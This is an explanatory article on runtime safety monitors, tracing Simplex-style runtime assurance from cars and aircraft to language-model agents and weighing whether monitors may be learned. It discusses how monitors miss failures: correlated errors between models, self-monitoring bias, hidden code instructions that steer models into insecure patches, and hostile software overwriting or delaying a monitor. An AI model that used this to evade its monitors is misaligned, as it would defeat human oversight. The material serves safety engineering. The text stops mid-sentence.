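# Adding independent runtime safety monitors to AI systems already in use, and whether the monitors may be learned

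## How a runtime safety monitor works

A runtime safety monitor watches a system while it operates and overrides it when it is about to do harm. Transport has long used monitors that brake a train whose driver has passed a red signal, or pull a fighter aircraft out of a dive. AI developers now put monitors around trained models too. For example, a program may block a dangerous command that a language model has just issued. The *monitored system* may be a human pilot, ordinary software or a trained model. The *fallback* is the safe action that takes over after an override, such as braking, levelling the wings or refusing a command. Engineers often call the whole arrangement runtime assurance.

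A runtime monitor lets engineers base their safety proof on something smaller than the whole system. Commercial aviation requires certain failures to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give as a probability of one in a billion. For machine-learning components, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted way even to determine the failure rate. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, with a monitor, the proof gets no harder as the monitored system grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after every update. They also caution that a monitor can add to people's confidence in a system but cannot replace that confidence.

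Two questions about monitors matter most for AI. The first is whether regulators and legislators can require independent monitors on systems already in use, and by what date, since many products that contain trained models operate without one. The second, on which engineers disagree, is whether the monitor may itself be a trained model. People write the logic of a *fixed-rule monitor*, and none of its parameters come from data. A *learned monitor*, such as a neural classifier or a second language model, has parameters fitted to data, so it may share the weaknesses that made a monitor necessary.

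### One cycle of the architecture

In a car where a neural network recognises obstacles and driving software chooses the speed, the monitor repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors supply the distance to the nearest obstacle and the car's speed as inputs. The driving software, here the monitored system, proposes a command, such as holding the current speed. The monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time after carrying out that command, and compares the result with a *trigger threshold*, a limit the designers set beforehand. A *switch* connects the brakes to one of two controllers, the driving software or the fallback. While the car is on the safe side of the threshold, the switch passes the driving software's command through unchanged. Once the car crosses the threshold, the switch gives control of the brakes to the fallback, which applies them fully.

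*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the aviation standard of that name, describes an additional component called an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency so that corrupt readings cannot disable the monitor. Designers must also decide when the monitored system regains control. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, for example until the car stops or a person resets the switch. Without a latch or a similar remedy, the system can chatter, switching back and forth between the two controllers near the threshold, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers.

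Designers must also choose what the monitor observes. If it checks the inputs, they need to know which inputs the monitored system will mishandle. If it checks the outputs, they don't need to know this, but someone has to define a safe output. Fenn and colleagues note how hard this is when the monitor has no access to the inputs. They also describe a monitor with its own sensors, which detect conditions, such as low light, in which the neural network performs badly.

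### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The arrangement descends from the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller that may be too complex to verify, a high-assurance controller that is simple enough to verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the term to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

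Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates a runtime safety monitor with a sorting example. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a verified check tests whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts them instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and it usually arrives quickly.

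Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. It is easier to check whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still stabilise, so Sha's decision logic does that instead. It rejects the command if the system might end up outside those states, and otherwise accepts it, whether or not the command is correct. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

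This range is the recovery region, and finding it takes most of the effort. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, lists what the region must guarantee: the decision logic can take control away before the system breaks a limit, the trusted controller can manage the system from that point on, and the path that follows stays within the limits. For control systems, Sha defined the region as the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits and that the system, once inside, never leaves under the trusted controller. Engineers still build on this design, Simplex. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends it for real-time systems with little computing power. Like Sha, the paper says the difficulty is finding a switching rule that is safe without being needlessly restrictive.

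### The braking example

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act while stopping is still possible. Let the car travel at speed v, let τ be the delay between the trigger and the first effect of the brakes, and let a be the deceleration. During the delay the car covers vτ. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the monitor must trigger when the obstacle is nearer than

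0.3 · 15 + 15² / (2 · 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 m.

If the threshold is exactly this distance and every figure is right, the car stops with its bumper touching the obstacle. The monitor also checks only at intervals, so the car can cross the threshold between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the recovery region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. At ten checks a second, a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between checks, so the threshold rises to 24.75 m.

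If rain cuts the available braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 4.5 + 28.1 = 32.6 m to stop. If the monitor triggers at the dry-road threshold of 23.25 m, the car will still be doing 8.7 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. Using 32.6 m in all weathers would prevent this crash, but it would also cause *false stops* in ordinary traffic, where the monitor overrides a system that was behaving safely. Suppose that on a dry day the driving software approaches a queue of stationary cars, planning to brake gently at 4 m/s² from 30.1 m away and stop 2 m behind the last car. The monitor triggers at 32.6 m, before the software has begun to brake, and stops the car abruptly about 9 m short of the queue. With the dry-road threshold, recalculated as the car slows, the monitor would never have intervened.

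Waiting for several readings to agree before triggering would filter out some spurious alarms, but each extra 0.1 s of waiting adds 1.5 m of travel at this speed. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, cite aerospace guidance that designers should allow for both resistance to nuisance triggers and the time that confirmation takes. The right balance depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest suspicion of a person in the way, with combat aircraft, whose pilots may turn off a system after one unnecessary manoeuvre.

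### The same parts around a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. The model only produces text, and other software carries out the calls, so an obvious place for a monitor is at a gate between the model and its tools.

| Part | Car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
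| Inputs | Distance and speed | The proposed tool call, the task, the record of earlier calls |
| Monitored system | Driving software | The language model |
| Monitor | Stopping-distance calculation | Written rules, a trained classifier or a second language model |
| Trigger threshold | 23.25 m at 15 m/s | A forbidden command, or a risk score above a set value |
| Switch | Selector ahead of the brakes | A gate that holds each call until the check finishes |
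| Fallback | Full braking | Refusing the call, halting the agent or asking a person |

The agent is easier to monitor than the car in one respect, because the gate can usually hold a call for as long as the check takes, while the car keeps moving. But there is no equation for the agent's recovery region. Deleting a file is recoverable if a backup exists, sending a confidential document to a stranger is not, and a series of calls can do damage even if each looks harmless alone.

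Halting is a suitable fallback only if the system is safe when stopped. A stationary car usually is, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers may instead compute a circle in which it can loiter safely. Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also be unsafe, in which case the fallback has to undo the work or finish it. If the monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records between databases, both copies may be unusable. If an agent has opened a firewall for maintenance, refusing its next call may leave the network exposed.

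*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three types of response. A fail-safe response takes the system to a state of minimal risk, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational response switches to a backup that keeps the essential function running. A fail-degraded response keeps the system running with reduced performance, as when a car slows down and asks the driver to take over. An agent in this degraded state might still be allowed to read files but not to change them.

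### Coverage, false stops and the accident rate

*Coverage* is the share of the monitored system's dangerous failures that the monitor catches in time to prevent harm. The last words matter, because an alarm that comes after the last chance to brake adds nothing to coverage, and neither does a timely alarm with no workable fallback behind it. (Nagarajan and colleagues use the word for something else, the range of operating conditions in which both a monitor and a fallback are available.) If every dangerous failure would otherwise end in an accident, then

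accident rate = (rate of dangerous failures) × (1 − coverage) + (rate of accidents that false stops cause).

Suppose a fleet of cars has 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and each one causes an accident unless a monitor catches it. A monitor with 90% coverage misses one. If it also makes 200 false stops in that time, and one in a thousand leads to a rear-end collision, the total is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 accidents. If the designers then widen the margin, so that coverage rises to 95% and false stops rise to 1,000, the total increases to 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 accidents, even though the monitor catches more failures.

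Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues generalize this accounting in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Their *safety gain* is the hazard that the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is what remains, and the two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. The gain can be negative if overrides do more harm than good. *Availability cost* separately measures the useful operation lost. They stress that these scores hold only for the model and setting tested. This qualifies the advantage Hobbs and colleagues claim for updates, since a stopping-distance proof still holds after the driving software is updated, but a coverage figure measured on the old version's mistakes may not.

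Yang and Wang tested a monitor on a neural pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked a written rule that the detector must report any pedestrian within 30 m with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector fell short of the safety requirement 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor flagged 29 of these, or 93.5%. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. The 93.5% measures only detection, so coverage could be lower once the time needed to brake is included. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per 100, at 95% confidence.

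Results from camera-based aircraft landing are less encouraging. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), three types of monitor working together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error. They also reduced availability by about 0.3 and had a significant false alarm rate.

### How a monitor differs from other safeguards

A warning light relies on a person to act. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that cockpit warnings and his instructor's radio calls failed to rouse him, and that Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, pulled the aircraft up.

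Pre-release tests can keep a bad model off the market, but they offer no protection when a released model is given a case that nobody tested. Outside auditors review records and samples, either after the fact or at intervals. They can demand changes that prevent future accidents, but they aren't there to interrupt an accident as it happens. The monitor itself still needs tests and audits, since somebody has to measure its coverage.

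An emergency shutdown switch comes closer, since it acts on a running system. One example is the full-shutdown capability that a California bill of 2024 would have required of AI developers. Such a switch depends on a person who is watching to recognise the danger and react. If that takes 1.5 s, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 22.5 m in the meantime, almost the entire distance in the braking example. Shutdown also stops the whole system instead of replacing one unsafe action, which brings back the problem of the half-moved database. However, a person can respond to dangers that the designers never wrote into the monitor, including a failure of the monitor.

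## What makes a monitor independent of the system it checks

A monitor prevents an accident only if it works when the monitored system fails. If one cause can make both fail together, the monitor may do well in tests and still be useless when the system fails. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and a monitor is *independent* if it shares no such causes with the system. They achieve independence by keeping parts of the monitor separate from the system, but a design can separate one part and share all the others.

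### What can be separated

Separate hardware and power supplies protect against little more than physical faults such as a burnt-out chip or a blown fuse. If a carmaker runs the same driving software on two computers, each with its own battery, and uses one to check the other, both have the same bugs and will compute the same wrong speed, so the check will miss the error. Duplication can fail to protect even against physical faults. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration disrupted all three parts of a triply redundant system.

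Separate sensors guard against bad readings. Nuclear plants commonly have protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If a plant sent all these readings to one program on one computer, it could still detect an emergency when a thermometer stuck, but not when the program crashed. Airbus flight controls use diverse software, but an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 because the program that filtered false spikes out of the angle-of-attack readings had a poor algorithm and no diverse backup.

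Separate design means solving the same problem in a different way. Two programs that use different algorithms but run on one computer and read one sensor are separate only in design. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, separates its channels further. Its primary channel contains about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary channel is much simpler, hard-wired, and doesn't depend on software.

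The independence of learned components depends on their training data and model family as much as on their code. A developer could train two pedestrian detectors on photographs from different cities and run both on one chip behind one camera. The detectors should make somewhat different mistakes, because a scene that is rare in one set of photographs may be common in the other, but mud on the lens would still obstruct the view of both.

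A separate organisation brings different people, habits and commercial interests. But if two firms each write a program from the same specification, using the same textbook method, any error in the specification or the textbook ends up in both programs.

Finally, a monitor needs authority that the monitored system cannot revoke. A developer might use a second copy of an agent's language model to approve or block the agent's tool calls, running it on the same server but under an account the agent cannot alter. This monitor shares everything with the agent except control over tool calls, so it will probably make the same mistakes, but the agent can't switch it off. But a monitor with its own hardware, data and design gives little protection if the agent has administrator rights and can edit the list of forbidden commands. At Sizewell B, the complicated software and the simple circuit can each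 shut down the reactor alone, so the software cannot stop the circuit from doing so.

### Why two good components fail together

Two failures are statistically independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If a system and its monitor fail independently, with probabilities pA and pB on a randomly chosen *demand* (an occasion on which a component must respond correctly), the probability that both fail is pA·pB. Two components that each fail on 1% of demands would then fail together on one demand in 10,000.

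Two programs written separately usually fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, because some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, trace this explanation to a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee. Of all the programs that competent teams might have written for a job, let θ(x) be the share that fail on demand x, and let p be the average of θ over all demands. If two teams work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this is p² plus the variance of θ. The variance is positive unless every demand is equally hard, so the average is usually higher than the p² expected if the programs failed independently.

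In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB:

P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and each component fails on 90% of those. The rest are easy, and each component fails on 0.1% of them. Then

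pA = pB = 0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.001 = 0.00999

P(both fail) = 0.01 · 0.9² + 0.99 · 0.001² = 0.0081.

The product pA·pB is 0.0001, so the components fail together about 81 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When the system fails, the probability that the monitor also fails is 0.0081/0.00999, or 81%. If every failure is dangerous, a monitor that is right on 99% of demands has a coverage of only 19%.

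If the monitor's hard demands are instead a different 1%, each component still fails on 0.999% of demands, but both fail on only 0.0019%, about a fifth of the product of their failure rates. The covariance is negative, and coverage is 99.8%. Testing each component separately would give the same results in both cases, so a designer couldn't use those tests to determine whether the monitor covers 19% of failures or nearly all of them. Littlewood and Povyakalo call it a moot point whether engineers can force two methods to differ this much in practice.

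They also describe a licensing case in which engineers needed a two-channel protection system to fail on no more than one demand in a million. The engineers put the channels' failure probabilities at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and multiplied them. They argued that both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for modest dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that anybody can trade one against the other like this, and instead ask the assessor for a probability d that the channels are *worse* than independent. In the worst case consistent with that doubt, the failures of the better channel are all failures of the other channel too, which gives

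P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d)·pA·pB + d·pA,

where pA is the smaller of the two. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and d is 10%, the bound is about 1 in 10,000, some hundred times the product. Even a little doubt about independence therefore dominates the result. Tests of the whole system can reduce the doubt, but they may take a long time. With channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands, a claim of one in a million needs 43,667 demands without a failure if the initial doubt is 10%, and 1,055 if it is 1%.

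Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failure at the reliability life-critical systems need. Littlewood and Rushby later found a way to avoid this problem for monitors so simple that they may have no faults.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption, which underlies *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had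 to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. A calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 if the programs failed independently. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

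Programs from the two universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although independence would predict less than one shared failure. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear.

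The experiment used a single, small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities suggests, not that it never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

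In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

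Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of all failures came from one very bad program, which the other two could outvote. At the 95th percentile, voting made almost no difference, with 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three. Redundancy helped when only one program made a mistake, but hardly at all when many programs made the same one.

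Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with more varied tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming problems to twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt, so a developer who wants diversity should use different models.

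### Shared errors between language models

A language model monitoring another can't catch mistakes it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using 71 models and 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, though that baseline is rather low, since good exam questions include wrong answers that tempt everybody. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after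 controlling for developer and architecture.

Some of the models then served as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was larger for models from the judge's own developer. A monitor that marked a wrong answer as right in this way would miss a failure.

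A judge from another developer doesn't fully solve the problem, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They defined a similarity score

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of this was deserved, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the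 Qwen family rated a small Qwen model at 71% correct and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, better models will not automatically make more independent monitors. This evidence is correlational, however. A causal test would require making one model less similar to another without changing its ability, and nobody has done this yet.

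A monitor is most similar to the system it checks when a model checks itself, a common design in coding agents. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models this way. In one experiment, a model wrote patches for software bugs and then rated whether they were correct. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. The figure was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new conversation, as text from the user. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in the code that led the model to write insecure patches. The model was up to five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where it had written it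 as in a new one.

The position of the patch in the conversation mattered. Telling the model that it had written the patch, or giving it a larger budget for reasoning, made little difference. An easy remedy is therefore to show the same model the action in a fresh conversation. This removes one cause of error that the monitor shares with the system, but the model's other blind spots remain. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short tasks, so the size of the effect in long-running agents is unknown.

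### Three hard cases

**A fixed-rule monitor that reads the same camera** is designed separately from the system it checks but shares its sensor. Suppose the fleet in the earlier example has 10 dangerous failures per million hours, 3 because glare or dirt hides an obstacle from the camera and 7 because the neural network misreads a clear image. A rule that works from the same images can catch at most those 7, which limits its coverage to 70%, unless it also treats a washed-out image as a reason to brake. It could then catch some of the other 3, but not those where the image looks normal and the obstacle is missing.

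The rule's independence also depends on what it takes from the camera. If it uses only the neural detector's reports, as Yang and Wang's monitor did, it inherits the detector's confident mistakes. A rule that works from the raw image would avoid those mistakes, but it would need another way to find pedestrians. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, suggests that a monitor could share the system's sensors if it interprets their data with different or simpler machine learning, or none. The monitor's job may be easier than the system's. For example, lane-keeping software has to find the lane, while its monitor only has to check that nothing is in the way. But Rushby leaves open whether separate interpretation is enough when the sensors are shared. In a car, adding a cheap radar would remove much of the doubt.

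A learned monitor from another company can be a separate model and still be trained on largely the same data as the system it checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning among the likely reasons. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that surprises everyone makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, coming from a different company is weak evidence that a monitor is independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another developer, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

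These studies mostly measure models that answer the same question, whereas a monitor judges whether a proposed action is safe, which may be easier than working out what to do. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight is promising where checking is easier than solving, but expect that similarity between models could still affect it. The best evidence is a count of how many of the monitored system's real failures, including those in long tasks, the monitor catches. Developers have to repeat the count when they retrain the system. Another model's failures are not an adequate substitute. Khullar and colleagues found that self-monitors scored 0.99 on patches another model had written, but much lower on their own patches.

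A developer can give its own monitor separate hardware, sensors and training data, and it has the failure records needed to test the monitor. Knight and Leveson's experiment also suggests that an outside team would make many of the same technical mistakes as the developer. On technical grounds alone, a well-separated in-house monitor can be more independent than an outsider's monitor built on the same model as the system it checks.

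False stops annoy customers and immediately cost the developer money, whereas missed failures are rare and may never be discovered. A developer under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to loosen the trigger threshold or count a doubtful case as safe. It may also switch the monitor off, even if the monitored system cannot. Independence rules for auditors address a similar conflict of interest. An outside body could reduce the conflict without operating the monitor if it approved the threshold, was told of every change and could inspect the raw record of stops and misses.

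## The argument that monitors must not be learned

Some safety engineers hold that a monitor must not be a trained model, because nobody can prove enough about a trained model to rely on it. A monitor senses what is happening, decides whether to trigger, switches control and hands over to a fallback. The claim has three forms. In the strong form, none of these four parts may be learned. A car's monitor could then consist of a radar, a stopping-distance formula, a selector and the brakes. In the middle form, only the sensing may be learned, so a neural network could report the distance to an obstacle while a written formula decides when to brake. The weak form allows any number of learned monitors, provided that at least one channel with no learned parts can stop the system and no learned component can overrule that channel.

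The engineers who developed the argument mostly defend its milder forms. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds an internal model of the world, and action, which relies on that model. It argues that engineers can usually guard the actions with traditionally engineered monitors, which is close to the middle form. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, concede more. They would build guards from highly assured traditional software "or possibly AI/ML software that is diverse" from the main software. They allow the second option because perception is difficult without AI.

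The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim that a system is safe needs a justified limit on the failures that remain.
2. Testing cannot justify a very low limit.
3. An ordinary monitor does not solve the problem, because its failures are correlated with the system's, and engineers therefore cannot simply multiply the two failure rates.
4. A *possibly perfect* monitor does solve it. This is a monitor so simple and well analysed that there is a real probability it will never fail.
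5. Only a small, fully specified component can be possibly perfect.
6. A learned component cannot be.

### How far testing can go

Under American guidance for airliners, catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Littlewood and Rushby show how this leads to a limit of one in a billion per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft, so each must occur less than once in a billion hours. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) cites a similarly strict nuclear claim of one failure in a billion demands for the combined safety systems of a British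 reactor design.

A system that fails with probability p on each trial passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. That means 3,000 trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a fleet of 100 aircraft would have to fly for 10,000 years. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000, but only if the test cases occur as often as they do in real operation and the testers can reliably tell a right response from a wrong one. Rushby adds that a system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of completing another 100,000.

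One objection is that a developer can put a language-model agent through 300,000 simulated tasks, while no aircraft manufacturer could run that many test flights. This is a good answer for modest targets, since a learned monitor could pass the 3,000 trials that a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires. But the result holds only if the simulated tasks resemble the real ones and come in the same proportions, and attackers deliberately look for tasks that the developer didn't simulate. The difficulty of predicting how people will use an agent therefore limits testing more than the number of trials a developer can run.

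A more basic objection is that a monitor can prevent accidents even if nobody has proved a limit on how likely it is to fail. Littlewood and Rushby accept much of this. They see ample evidence that diverse designs improve reliability on average, but very little evidence of how much they improve any particular system. The argument therefore restricts what developers may claim about a monitor more than which monitor they may install. If a system has no monitor, adding a learned one is probably an improvement, as long as its false stops do little harm. The developer needs a proven limit once it relies on the monitor, for example by letting an agent make payments that a person used to approve.

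Adding an ordinary monitor doesn't get around the limits of testing, because its failures are correlated with the system's. If a system fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor fails once in 100, both would fail together once in 100,000 demands if their failures were independent. With a 10% doubt about independence, the bound from Littlewood and Povyakalo is about 1 in 9,000. An assessor could apply this bound to a learned monitor, but would have to be 90% sure that the two components' failures are no more likely to coincide than independent failures would be. That would be hard to defend if both components were language models, because language models often make the same mistakes.

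### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

For a monitored system A and its monitor B, Littlewood and Rushby avoid the correlation by asking for the probability q that B is not *perfect*, instead of estimating how often B fails, as an assessor normally would. A perfect component never has a critical failure, however long it operates. They chose "perfect" over "correct" because engineers judge correctness against requirements that are often very detailed, whereas perfection concerns only the failures that matter for safety.

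Take a protection system like the one at Sizewell B, where either channel can shut down the reactor. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. Every failure of the system is therefore a case in which A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) · q.

An assessor who learns that B is imperfect learns nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The conditional probability is therefore just pA, the ordinary failure probability of A, and

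P(system fails) ≤ pA · q.

The inequality is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does, when such a B may still work on most demands.

This reasoning would fail if q were replaced by B's failure probability, because A and B tend to fail on the same hard demands. But a hard demand does not make B more likely to contain a fault, because any fault was there before the demand arrived. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two urns. One holds every demand the system could meet, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, with a black ball for each program that contains a fault. The colour of a ball drawn from the first urn does not affect the colour of a ball drawn from the second.

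If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is

0.001 · 0.01 = 0.00001.

Testing the whole system to show this would take about 300,000 failure-free trials. With the bound, the engineers need some 3,000 trials of A and an argument that B has at most a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault. This argument can rest on a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. If the final evaluation reveals even one fault, the claim no longer holds and the engineers have to replace B entirely. Littlewood and Rushby regard a probability of such a fault between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible. They use the cautious figure of 1 in 100 because, they admit, nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

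Belief in perfection is also worth more over a long service life than a good test record. Rushby writes the probability that a component survives n demands as

f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁿ,

where f is the probability that it has no faults and p is its failure probability if it has some. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. A component that is 90% likely to be free of faults has at least a 90% chance of surviving any length of service. That isn't enough by itself, since among ten aircraft types with this rating one would probably have faults. Experience has to supply the rest, and Rushby notes that useful predictions then reach up to about ten times as far as the failure-free record. A new aircraft type can build up this record gradually, because only a few aircraft fly in the first months.

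Such evidence is realistic only for small components. At Sizewell B, nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary channel's software was free of faults, so the requirement for that channel was at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers might have made that claim for the simpler secondary channel. Littlewood and Rushby also point to tools that automatically generate a provably correct monitor from a formal statement of the condition it should watch.

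Even if a small monitor has been proved correct, the rest of the computer can still make it fail. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) describes how faulty or hostile software may overwrite the monitor's memory or delay the monitor so that a correct override comes too late. De Niz proposes running the monitor under a verified hypervisor, a thin layer of software that keeps programs apart, with a protected timer that triggers the monitor on schedule.

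A monitor that watches a system continuously doesn't respond to separate demands, so Littlewood and Rushby state the bound for such monitors as a rate:

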